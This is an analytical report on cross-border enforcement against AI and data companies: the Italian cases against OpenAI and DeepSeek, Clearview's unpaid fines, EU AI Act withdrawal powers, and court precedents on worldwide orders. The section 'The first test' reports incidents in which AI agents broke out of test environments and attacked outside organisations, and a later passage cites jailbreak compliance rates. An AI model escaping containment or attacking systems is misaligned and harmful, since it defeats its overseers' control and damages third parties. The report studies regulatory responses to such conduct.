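Clearview has mostly not contested data-protection orders in the EU. The French, Greek, Italian and Dutch authorities have fined it a total of roughly €100 million, and several authorities have banned its data processing. noyb reports that the company neither challenged these decisions nor complied with them, and that the authorities have found no way to enforce them. noyb is not neutral, since it filed complaints against Clearview in 2021, but the result is unsurprising because Clearview keeps its money in the United States, where the authorities cannot reach it.

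noyb has therefore tried the criminal law. The GDPR lets member states add criminal penalties of their own, and Austria has done so for some breaches. The group filed a complaint with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its managers, who could face prison. Criminal procedure also gives prosecutors ways of working together across the EU that privacy authorities lack. Even so, they would probably need a manager to come to Europe, as Turkey needed Lieutenant Demons to come ashore in Constantinople. So far the complaint is only a request to prosecutors, who may decide not to act on it.

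Clearview gave up its Canadian customers before anyone ordered it to, because a small market was not worth the trouble. It refused to remove Canadians from its database, which would have meant changing the product it sells everywhere else. A developer might well respond to a foreign government in the same way, agreeing to stop serving a model locally but refusing a later request to delete the weights.

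### OpenAI leaves Italy and comes back

On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's public release, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. The order followed press reports of a data leak. Italy could not have switched off the servers in the United States. OpenAI itself blocked users in Italy, though some found ways round the block.

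On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban in return for a list of changes, and ChatGPT was back in Italy by the end of the month. Within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, given people a way to keep their data out of training, and introduced an age check. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a Cross-Border Data Forum commentary on the episode, treats these changes as more important than any fine. It also credits pressure from European regulators with getting OpenAI and other companies to establish themselves in the EU.

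This argument is convincing for the product changes, which OpenAI made to a deadline and from the Garante's list, but less so for the European office. OpenAI told the court in Rome that it had set up its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order. The company was already preparing to do business in Europe, so it had more to lose from defying the order than a company that planned to stay away, which may also be why it obeyed so quickly.

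The Garante kept investigating, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. It had found that OpenAI:

- failed to notify it of the leak;
- trained its models without first identifying a legal basis for using personal data;
- gave people inadequate information about what it did with their data;
- had no system for checking users' ages;
- did not carry out the publicity campaign that the Garante had required in 2023.

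OpenAI also had to pay for a six-month campaign in the Italian media. Neither the fine nor the campaign required OpenAI to change its models, although the Garante had found fault with how it trained them.

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. One was that the Garante had not properly explained why the GDPR applied to the company from the day ChatGPT was launched, so even a cooperative company disputed how far the law reached. In March 2025 the court suspended payment of the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee from a bank or insurer for the full €15 million, and OpenAI did so. If Italy had won, it could have collected the money, which nobody has managed to do from Clearview.

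### How an Irish office undid an Italian fine

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's ordinary court of first instance, annulled the whole decision by Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, because the Garante was no longer the right authority to make it.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop", a company that has an establishment in the EU and whose processing affects people in several member states normally deals with one lead authority, in the country of its main or only establishment. That authority consults the others and takes the decision, which avoids dozens of parallel cases. For many American technology firms, the lead authority is the Irish Data Protection Commission. A company with no establishment in the EU can face the authorities of all the member states at once, each acting for people in its own country.

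OpenAI's status changed during the Italian case. The Garante formally opened proceedings on 26 January 2024, and on 15 February the Irish authority recognised OpenAI Ireland as the company's establishment. The Garante issued its fine nearly nine months later.

The GDPR has no explicit rule for when a company sets up its first EU establishment during a case. In a 2019 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities meet, said that the authority in charge must then hand the case to the new lead authority, unless it has already made a final decision. The Garante thought that this applied only to ongoing breaches. It sent those to Ireland and kept the ones it considered finished, such as the failure to report the leak.

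The judge, Damiana Colla, disagreed. The board had written that its opinion "mainly" concerned continuing breaches, so it had not excluded finished ones. The Garante's approach would also force a court to decide what kind of breach had occurred before it knew which authority could investigate. The date of the final decision was a clearer test. Other national authorities had also already passed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

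Christakis had called the original fine Europe's first for generative AI. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary from his research group in Grenoble, objects that the ruling may leave no authority able to hear the case. Italy can no longer hear it, and Ireland may not be able to either, because the Irish authority gets its power from OpenAI's Irish establishment, which didn't yet exist at the launch. The commentary applies the same reasoning to DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that about a dozen European authorities were investigating separately. If DeepSeek got an office recognised in one member state a month before a fine was due, every pending case would move there and might end there.

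The Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm is less concerned. Its *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) treats the case as simply transferred to the Irish authority, which will presumably deal with the alleged breaches. The board's opinion supports this reading, since it provides for cases to continue under the new lead authority. But the opinion is guidance, and the ruling did not explain why the Irish authority would have competence over conduct that predates OpenAI's Irish office. If Ireland punished OpenAI for its conduct in 2022, the company would have an obvious ground of appeal. The Grenoble commentary suggests that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

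No European penalty for the launch of ChatGPT still stands. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany had also opened investigations, and an official from another country told Christakis that its decision was about to appear. By March 2026 none had published a decision, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

The ruling does less to weaken the power to block a service. The judge noted that Article 66 of the GDPR still lets any national authority take provisional measures when it considers them urgent. These measures apply only in that authority's own country and last at most three months. Italy could therefore probably repeat its 2023 order even now that OpenAI has an office in Dublin, but it would have to involve other European authorities to keep the block in place for longer than three months.

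If a company has an office in Ireland, the Irish authority can also take it to court there. In August 2024 the authority applied urgently to the Irish High Court to stop X, the social network, from using EU users' public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Two months earlier the authority had persuaded Meta to pause its plans to train on Europeans' public posts, and the pause lasted nearly a year. Neither case took a model out of service, but both companies changed what they were doing within weeks, whereas Clearview has ignored much heavier penalties for years.

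### DeepSeek's two answers

The Hangzhou company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and within days its app was the most downloaded on American iPhones. On 28 January, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, sent DeepSeek questions, including whether it stored users' data in China. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it.

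The Garante found the website still working in Italy, and people who had already registered could still use the service. On 30 January it banned DeepSeek from processing the data of people in Italy. The ban was still in force a year later, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a study of how regulators around the world responded. The study lists investigations, complaints or warnings in a dozen other EU countries, but no ban in any of them on use by the general public. Several authorities instead warned people directly. Luxembourg's, for example, told users never to enter personal or confidential data.

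DeepSeek's claim that EU law did not apply to it was weak but not absurd. For the GDPR to apply to a foreign company, the company must aim its service at people in the EU, and DeepSeek was in effect saying that Italians had found it by themselves. That is hard to believe, because its app was in the Italian app stores until regulators asked about it. Every European authority that considered the claim rejected it. In February 2025 DeepSeek added a section for European users to its privacy policy, which is hard to reconcile with its claim.

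Regulators have made doubtful legal claims too. The Berlin authority accused DeepSeek of breaking the GDPR's rules on transferring data to other countries. Christakis points out in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that these rules apply when a company or processor covered by the GDPR sends data to someone else abroad. When a person in Berlin types into DeepSeek's website, the data go straight to the company in China, and the European Data Protection Board's guidelines do not count this as a transfer. DeepSeek still has to keep the data secure and have a legal basis for using them. The Garante based its objection to storage in China on the duty of security, which makes its order stronger.

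South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission wrote to DeepSeek at about the same time as the Garante did. The company admitted that it had failed to take Korean law into account when it launched worldwide. On 15 February, it withdrew its app from Korean app stores at the commission's request, though people who already had the app could keep using it.

The commission found that DeepSeek had been sending what Korean users typed to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a company linked to TikTok's owner ByteDance. DeepSeek stopped this on 10 April. By then it had also appointed a local representative, let users keep their prompts out of training, and supplied a privacy policy in Korean. It added an age check during the inspection. The app returned on 28 April, a little over ten weeks after its removal. The commission planned to check DeepSeek's compliance at least twice a year.

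### Why did South Korea do better?

Christakis and Raj offer three explanations for the difference. The Korean commission had a reputation for tough enforcement and had recently ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. Korean law made foreign companies more accountable through their local offices. And South Korea may have mattered more to DeepSeek commercially than any single European country.

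The commission's reputation may have worried DeepSeek, but it is hard to see what the commission could have done to a model in Hangzhou. DeepSeek had no registered representative in the country when the commission first wrote to it, so officials had to use email. The Garante also had a reputation, because it had forced OpenAI to block access from Italy two years earlier. Both regulators could cut DeepSeek off from their local markets but could not easily do anything more.

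The timing weakens the explanation based on Korean law. South Korea strengthened its rule on local representatives in April 2025, after DeepSeek had withdrawn its app, appointed a representative and made most of the changes. The new rule also applies to foreign companies that already have a business unit in South Korea, and DeepSeek apparently had none.

The remaining explanation, the value of the market, is plausible but hard to test. Christakis and Raj have no figures for what DeepSeek hoped to earn in either place, and its chatbot is free. South Korea is a larger market for AI than Greece, yet DeepSeek complied even faster in Greece. On 21 May 2025 the Greek authority ordered DeepSeek to appoint the EU representative that Article 27 requires, and a week later the company named Prighter, a firm in Vienna. DeepSeek had gone without a representative for four months after the Italian ban,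 while authorities complained that it lacked one.

The Greek case suggests another explanation, that the demands differed. Hiring a firm was enough to comply with the Greek order. The Korean commission gave DeepSeek a list of defects that a small company could fix in a few weeks, and it did not insist that DeepSeek stop storing Korean data in China. In Europe, storage in China is one of the main objections. To satisfy the strictest European authorities, DeepSeek might have to build a separate service on servers outside China, and it would still face a dozen investigations. It reportedly had fewer than 200 employees when R1 came out, so it may have met the easiest demands first.

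The contrast between the two regions is also a little smaller than it first appears. According to the study, DeepSeek's policy gives Europeans no clear way to refuse the use of their data for training. But Christakis, in a separate article, finds such a right in the current policy, along with a setting to turn training off. European authorities would have trouble checking from a distance whether the setting works.

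Tone probably also mattered, though an abrupt order alone does not drive away a company that wants to return. South Korea asked for a suspension and let existing users stay, while Italy imposed a ban two days after its first letter. But Italy had treated OpenAI just as abruptly in 2023, and OpenAI negotiated its return within a month.

### Did the bans fail?

DeepSeek has spread widely since regulators turned on it. Christakis and Raj cite an American government evaluation according to which downloads of its models rose by 960 per cent in the nine months after R1 appeared. They also report Microsoft's estimates of its share of the market in early 2026:

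| Country | DeepSeek's estimated market share |
|---|---|
| China | 89% |
| Belarus | 56% |
| Cuba | 49% |
| Russia | 43% |
| Iran | 25% |
| Syria | 23% |
| Ethiopia | 18% |
| Zimbabwe | 17% |

DeepSeek's share stayed low in North America and Europe. Christakis and Raj conclude that regulation at least partly held it back in the West and failed spectacularly in the rest of the world. Both conclusions need qualifying.

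The 960 per cent figure is the rise in downloads of DeepSeek's published weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share model files. The Garante banned DeepSeek's chatbot service, which sent Italians' data to China. A programmer who downloads the weights, whether in São Paulo or Milan, is not using that service, so the rise in downloads is almost no evidence of whether the ban worked.

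The market shares are more relevant because they are meant to measure use, although a competitor estimated them. But other explanations fit them at least as well as regulation does. Belarus, Cuba, Russia, Iran and Syria are under American sanctions or have little access to American services. In parts of Africa people value a free chatbot, and some Chinese phones come with DeepSeek installed. Europeans and Americans can choose among several well-known alternatives.

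DeepSeek's share is low across Western countries with very different rules, which suggests that competition explains much of it. If bans were the explanation, DeepSeek should be doing noticeably worse in Italy than in France or Germany, where no authority has banned it for the public. In the United States, the restrictions that Christakis and Raj describe mostly concern government staff and devices. Warnings and bad publicity may also have reduced use, but nobody has separated their effect from that of ChatGPT being more familiar.

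The Garante's order protects the data of people in Italy. The regulator did not try to stop people in other countries from using DeepSeek and had no authority to do so. The ban has partly succeeded in this aim, since the app left the Italian stores and the company has not won the right to return. But it has not made DeepSeek change how it stores Europeans' data, an outcome a privacy regulator would presumably have preferred to a permanent ban.

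Christakis and Raj have a stronger point about bargaining power. The European approach assumes that a company will accept EU rules to keep EU customers, so a threat to close the market works best on companies that already want to be in it. OpenAI behaved as this approach assumes. DeepSeek made some concessions, but it could grow quickly elsewhere without satisfying the Garante, and Clearview never depended on European customers.

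Growth abroad would matter much more if the order were meant to prevent a danger that crosses borders. An authority can sensibly protect privacy country by country, because keeping an Italian's data out of China helps that Italian whatever happens in Ethiopia. But if a model could help someone design a virus, people in Italy would remain at risk as long as anyone elsewhere could use it.

A privacy order may not address the dangers of a model even in the country that issues it. A company in Milan can run DeepSeek's published weights on its own computers without sending any data to China, which removes the Garante's main concern. Christakis cites tests in which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined copies run this way. Under well-known jailbreaks, DeepSeek's models complied with 94 to 100 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 5 to 12 per cent for the American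 models tested.

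## What can the European Union order under its AI Act?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to ask a developer to take an AI model off the market. This power comes from the AI Act, adopted in 2024, which covers AI models themselves. Italy's data-protection authority could stop a chatbot only by forbidding its owner to process personal data. The Commission enforces the rules on models through its AI Office and imposes any fines itself, so there should not be a dispute over which national regulator is in charge, like the one that ended the Italian case against OpenAI.

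These powers apply to general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many kinds of task and be built into many products. The Act places the heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", in practice the most advanced ones. The main test is whether training took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to the European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. These developers must look for and reduce risks of large-scale harm, report serious incidents, and keep their models secure.

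### Why the Act covers a company in San Francisco

Under Article 2, the Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Article 3 defines this as making the model available there for the first time. That means supplying it "for distribution or use on the Union market" in the course of business, whether paid or free. A free chatbot therefore counts. According to the European Commission's questions and answers, so does a model that customers can use only through the developer's own app.

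The Act can apply to a model wherever its servers are. If a company in Hangzhou trained a model in China, ran it in Singapore and sold subscriptions in Lyon, the model would fall under the Act. A company could still argue, as DeepSeek did in Italy, that it had never entered the market, because the Act's definitions do not settle how much a company must do before it is supplying Europeans.

*Article 54*, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, also requires a developer from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a model on the market. The representative checks that the developer has drawn up the technical documents and met its other duties, and keeps the documents available to regulators for ten years, according to *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.54*, a compliance summary by The Art of Service. The AI Office can write to the representative instead of the developer. A representative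 with reason to think the developer is breaking the Act must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute.

The AI Act's representative has a more demanding job than the representative under privacy law, who can be little more than a postal address. The AI Act's representative would have seen the paperwork, and their resignation would warn the AI Office. But they cannot switch the model off, and the Act's fines for general-purpose models fall on the developer. DeepSeek could hire a firm in Vienna for this work too, without moving anything into the EU that the Commission could seize.

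### From a question to a withdrawal

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three increasingly strong powers. The AI Office can demand documents and information under Article 91, evaluate the model under Article 92, and request changes or a withdrawal under Article 93.

The European Commission can evaluate a model when the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying. *Article 92*, in the Commission's text, also allows an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission. The final procedural rules, the Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), took effect on 10 August. They list what the evaluators may ask to see, including the source code, the weights, the computers that host the model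 and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging of what the evaluators do.

An American developer could find it hard to comply with the Commission. If it were under an export order like the one Anthropic received, which cut off even the UK's AI Security Institute, it would have to refuse the Commission or disobey the US government.

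Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition cases, in which companies avoid a finding that they broke the law by offering to change their behaviour. If talks fail, *Article 93* lets the Commission request that the developer meet its duties, put safeguards in place, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

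The dialogue with the provider is optional. The Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but it can request a model's withdrawal whenever that is necessary and appropriate. Read literally, this means the Commission needs more evidence to request a better safety filter than to request withdrawal. A court would probably not read it so literally, since EU law requires official measures to be proportionate. Still, the Commission would not have to finish its own evaluation before acting on strong evidence from elsewhere.

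The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal technical talks with developers as the Commission's "first tool of choice", with formal powers to be used only when talks are not sufficient.

### Must a developer obey a "request"?

A European Commission request to withdraw a model is an order in the sense that the developer can be fined for refusing it. The Commission's text of *Article 101* allows a fine if a developer intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93. Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Recital 169*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, confirms that the fines are meant to enforce such requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had told a member of the European Parliament that requests for information and access would become "mandatory"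 in August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. But these articles don't empower the Commission to carry out the withdrawal itself, for instance by closing a data centre or blocking a website.

It is less clear when the developer could go to court. Recital 169 makes all the Commission's decisions under the Act reviewable by the EU's Court of Justice, but Article 93 uses the word "decision" only for binding promises, not for requests. EU judges usually give more weight to what an official act does than to what it is called, so a developer could probably challenge a withdrawal request without first refusing it and waiting to be fined.

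Under the procedural rules, the Commission may also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, where there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Act's own articles on general-purpose models do not mention this power. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that on a first look the developer seems to have broken the Act. The rules set no maximum length for such an order and do not describe a hearing beforehand. Because "making available" includes continuing supply, the power appears to cover a model already on sale as well as a planned launch.

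This is the nearest European equivalent to Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, although Lutnick did not have to find that Anthropic had broken any rule. A developer would have good grounds to fight it:

- The Commission adopted the rules under two clauses of the Act that let it settle "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and fining procedures. Taking a product off the market before any such procedure has begun looks like much more than a detail. In competition law and in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lawmakers put the power to order interim measures in the legislation itself.
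- Article 101 provides a fine for refusing a requested measure but does not mention interim measures. If a developer ignored one, the Commission could apparently punish only the underlying breach.
- On the wording, the Commission can order interim measures only before it opens formal proceedings.

The clause was already in the draft that the Commission put out for comment, which Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* summarised. The Commission later gave developers more time to defend themselves against a fine, raising the minimum period for answering its preliminary findings from 14 days to 21. No court has yet considered the interim power.

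### Withdrawing a model that never left the data centre

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. Article 3 defines withdrawal as preventing a system "in the supply chain" from being made available on the market, and recall as getting the system returned to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. Both terms come from ordinary product law, where withdrawing a toaster removes it from shops and recalling it gets it back from buyers.

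A developer that runs a model on its own servers disables the model's use when it closes the app and API. That fits parts of the recall definition, even though no shop stocks the model and users have no copy to return. The copies that Amazon and Google run are more like goods in a supply chain. But the Commission can address an Article 93 request only to the provider, which for Claude is Anthropic, and Anthropic would then have to get its resellers to act.

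The Act defines recall as covering systems made available to "deployers", a term that excludes anyone using a system for personal, non-professional purposes. Read literally, a recall would end a law firm's use of Claude but not a teenager's personal use. A judge is unlikely to accept that distinction for a model, because the definition of recall does not formally apply to models. The Commission can also avoid the problem by asking the developer to restrict "making available on the market", a phrase whose definition includes general-purpose models.

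The Commission's power probably covers only the Union market, because that is the market the Act refers to. A developer that stops supplying the EU would then have done all the Commission can require, even if it still serves users in London and New York. The Act's definition of recall has no geographical limit, so the Commission might argue that a recall order can reach further. That argument would be strained, because the Act applies on the basis of supply in the EU and the risks that justify intervention are risks "at Union level". Courts have considered worldwide orders in other fields, but none has ruled on one under this Act.

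A request for safeguards is milder than a withdrawal, but it could change more for people outside Europe. If the Commission asked for a new filter, the developer might well install it for all users, because running a separate European version takes money and effort.

### What refusal would cost

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is higher only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, the maximum fine would be 30 per cent of annual turnover.

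A hypothetical developer with an annual turnover of €40 billion, including €6 billion from the EU, would face a maximum fine of €1.2 billion, or about ten weeks of its European sales. Leaving the EU would cost it €6 billion in sales every year, so if it had to choose between paying the fine once and leaving for good, it would pay.

The choice changes if the company can defy a withdrawal request and keep selling. Suppose the model brings in half of the company's European sales, or €250 million a month. Obeying then costs more than the fine after about five months. If the company saves €100 million a month in computing and other costs while the model is off, the break-even point moves to eight months. It is therefore cheaper to obey a request for a short withdrawal, but a company that considered only a single fine would keep the model running rather than withdraw it permanently.

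The Commission might fine the company again. It could presumably make a new request and punish another refusal, allowing at least 21 days for a reply to each set of preliminary findings. Article 101 also mentions "periodic penalty payments", which under other EU laws accumulate daily until a company obeys, but neither the Act's articles on these models nor the procedural rules set a rate for them or clearly authorise them. The American Kill Switch Act would allow penalties of up to $20 million a day, which at the maximum rate would pass €1.2 billion within about three months.

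The fine is weaker than its percentage suggests for two other reasons. It is based on the previous year's turnover, so for a company whose sales double every year it amounts to 1.5 per cent of current sales. It also has to be collected, and the procedural rules expect member states to help enforce payment at the Commission's request, which works if the company has money or property in Europe. The Commission has five years to fine past conduct, and longer if it investigates in the meantime, so a company that leaves the EU is still liable. However, it may then be in Clearview's position, owing a large fine but having no assets that European authorities can reach.

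Europe's share of a developer's business is probably the best guide to what it would do. If Europe provides 3 per cent of its turnover, the largest fine would equal a year of European sales, and leaving might look attractive. At 15 or 20 per cent, the developer has far too much to lose, in customers as well as fines. European banks and hospitals would be reluctant to build on a model that the Commission had asked its developer to withdraw, whatever the developer decided.

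### The first test

The Commission's first serious case concerns models that escaped during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. The Commission's powers under the Act took effect within days of OpenAI's disclosure. The unit responsible for using those powers had 36 people, according to The Next Web.

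In early September Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission had sent its first requests for information but did not name the recipients, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. Five days later Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's summary of the Euronews report, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

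On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would be a step towards a fine, but the Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a model before opening them. Proceedings don't guarantee a quick result either. Christoph notes that the Commission opened cases against X, TikTok and others soon after the Digital Services Act began to apply to large platforms, and that none of these early cases produced a fine in the first year.

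### Are tests in America any of Europe's business?

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a complete defense to the investigation. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market or into service. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models in research or prototyping before their release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly does not cover testing, and that it is a stretch to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) includes his comments and an unnamed Commission official's reply.

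The official accepted that the Commission would not police testing itself. But the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison shows why Europe might want jurisdiction, but it is weaker evidence that the Act provides it. International law may let a state regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home, but the EU did not write that rule into the Act's scope for models. The Act applies when a company supplies a model on the Union market in the course of business, and losing control of a model does not count as supplying it. The Act does mention "impact on the Union market" in its definition of systemic risk, but that definition describes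 which dangers a developer already covered by the Act must deal with.

The Commission has a better argument based on the duties of companies that do sell in Europe. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, sale or use. In its questions and answers, the Commission reads this alongside the research exemption and concludes that some duties begin before a model's release if the developer intends to release it. The industry code of practice, which both companies have signed, more explicitly calls for risk assessment throughout a model's life, including before it goes on the market, as Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the break-outs could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

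This argument does not depend on where the tests took place. If a developer watched a model escape in San Francisco and later sold it in Paris without dealing with the cause, the Commission could treat the sale as the breach and the escape as evidence, though the exemption would still protect the experiment. Recital 25, as published by the Future of Life Institute, supports this distinction between research and sale for AI systems, because it keeps the Act's duties in force once research leads to a product on the market. How much the argument helps in the present cases depends on which models escaped and what the companies did with them afterwards.

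The Act is much harder to apply to a model that the developer never releases. Pistillo, of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, argues that the Act covers many models that companies use only internally, unless they built and use them solely for scientific research. The European Commission's *General FAQ* partly supports this, saying that internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that helps run a chatbot for European customers might qualify. But the Act's separate rule on systems that a company puts into service for itself covers only "own use in the Union", which doesn't obviously include use by employees in California. California's own law, which Pistillo quotes, is clearer because it requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their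 models.

Even if the Commission wins the argument about scope, withdrawal is the wrong remedy for an unreleased model, because the model was never on the European market. The Commission could fine the company, or ask for better containment as a condition of continuing to sell its other models in Europe. The Commission would need the help of the American authorities or the developer's consent to have the model itself turned off.

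## Can a country order a model withdrawn everywhere?

No court appears to have ruled on a worldwide order against a general-purpose AI model. Courts have argued for years about orders in which a judge in one country decides what a search engine or social network may show people worldwide. Those rulings are the closest precedent, but only an analogy, because they concern websites, links and videos rather than a tool that can write software or help plan an attack.

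The developer's own country can most easily order a model withdrawn everywhere, as the US directive of June 2026 showed. This is harder for a country where the developer has only users and perhaps a sales office.

### The Canadian order against Google

The strongest authority for worldwide orders is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc.* (2017). Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, accused its distributor Datalink of passing off an Equustek product as its own and using Equustek's trade secrets to build a competing device. Datalink left the province, ignored several court orders and kept selling through its websites from an unknown location.

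Google removed 345 of Datalink's pages from its search results, but only on google.ca, and Datalink moved its goods to new pages. Equustek then asked the court to order Google to remove Datalink's websites from its results worldwide until the trial. The provincial courts agreed, and the Supreme Court upheld the order by seven votes to two.

Google did business in British Columbia through its advertising and search services, which gave the province's courts power over the company. Justice Rosalie Abella, writing for the majority, held that such a court can control a company's conduct anywhere in the world if its order would otherwise be ineffective. Most of Datalink's sales were to customers outside Canada, so Equustek would have kept losing business to the same websites if the order had applied only in Canada. Abella added that Google could make the change from wherever it controlled the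 search engine, without acting in every country, and Google accepted that this was fairly easy.

Google objected that the order violated comity, because a foreign court might have refused it or a foreign law might forbid Google to comply. Abella called this objection theoretical. Google acknowledged that most countries would probably treat the sale of pirated products as a legal wrong. It could also ask the British Columbia courts to change the order if it found that complying would break a foreign law.

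The two dissenting judges thought the temporary order was effectively permanent. It gave Equustek more than the company had originally sought from Datalink, so Equustek had little reason to go to trial. Equustek had been free to ask for a default judgment for about five years but hadn't. An AI model's commercial life could be much shorter than that, so a temporary order against a model could remain in force until the model was no longer commercially useful.

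### Two European rulings from 2019

People in the EU can ask a search engine to drop certain links from the results for their name, under the "right to be forgotten". In 2015 the French data-protection authority, CNIL, told Google to drop such links from every version of its search engine worldwide. According to European Law Blog's *Google v CNIL Case C-507/17* (2019), Google removed them only from its European versions and used geoblocking to hide them from people searching in France. CNIL fined Google €100,000, and Google appealed.

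In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the Court of Justice of the EU held that EU law did not require search engines to remove links worldwide. The court accepted that EU lawmakers could impose a worldwide duty, because a link seen outside the EU can affect a person inside it. But they had not done so, and many other countries do not recognise a right to have links removed or take a different approach to it. The same reasoning counts against using the AI Act to withdraw a model worldwide, because the Act does not address markets outside the EU.

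The case note *Google LLC v. Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL)* points out that the court also said EU law does not prohibit worldwide orders, which left room for national authorities to issue them. But in March 2020 France's highest administrative court annulled CNIL's fine because no French law had given the regulator the power to issue such orders.

Nine days after the Google ruling, the Court of Justice decided *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook*. Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian politician, wanted Facebook to remove allegedly defamatory content worldwide. The court held that the EU's directive on electronic commerce does not prevent a national court from ordering worldwide removal, provided the order respects international law. The directive sets no geographical limit, so the limit has to come from each country's law.

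Newspapers treated the decision as approval of worldwide orders, but several leading commentators, according to Mind Matters (2019), thought it only marked the line between EU law and national law. Courts elsewhere cited it anyway, including the Delhi High Court, which relied on it and on *Equustek* later that October in a defamation case brought by the yoga teacher Baba Ramdev. The court ordered platforms to remove material worldwide if it had been uploaded from India, but only to block it in India if it had been uploaded from abroad. A court that took the same approach to AI might claim worldwide power over a model run from servers in its country, but only local power over one run from abroad.

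### An eleven-second video

In April 2024 an attacker stabbed a bishop during a church service in Sydney, and a video of the attack spread on X. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, ordered X to take "all reasonable steps" to remove 65 posts containing the video. X hid the posts only from users with Australian internet addresses. The commissioner wanted them hidden from everyone, because many Australians use virtual private networks (VPNs), which make their connection appear to come from another country.

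In the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), Justice Kennett refused to extend a temporary order to hide posts worldwide, which he had granted three weeks earlier. He agreed with the commissioner that the law protects everyone physically in Australia, including people using VPNs. Neither side disputed that only worldwide removal would keep the posts from all of them. But Kennett did not think the law could reasonably require that. Worldwide removal would let an Australian official decide what people with no connection to Australia could see, and under the principle of comity, that decision is ordinarily left to their own governments. Parliament would have had to say clearly that it was giving the commissioner that power.

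Kennett also doubted that the order would work, because anyone determined to see the video could find it on other platforms. Expert witnesses for both sides agreed that an American court would not enforce an order against X, and Kennett thought courts bring themselves into disrepute by making orders they cannot enforce. The commissioner dropped the case in June 2024, so no appeal court reviewed Kennett's reasoning.

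Kennett was interpreting a statute, while Abella was applying a court's general power to prevent injustice. The facts also differed in a way that matters for AI. Datalink's sales to foreigners directly harmed a company in Canada, whereas a person in Norway who watches the stabbing video does little or no harm to anyone in Australia.

### How far should an order reach?

Dan Svantesson, a law professor at Bond University in Australia, uses the term "scope of jurisdiction" for the geographical area that an order should cover. A court may have the right to hear a case against a foreign company but no good reason to control what the company does in other countries.

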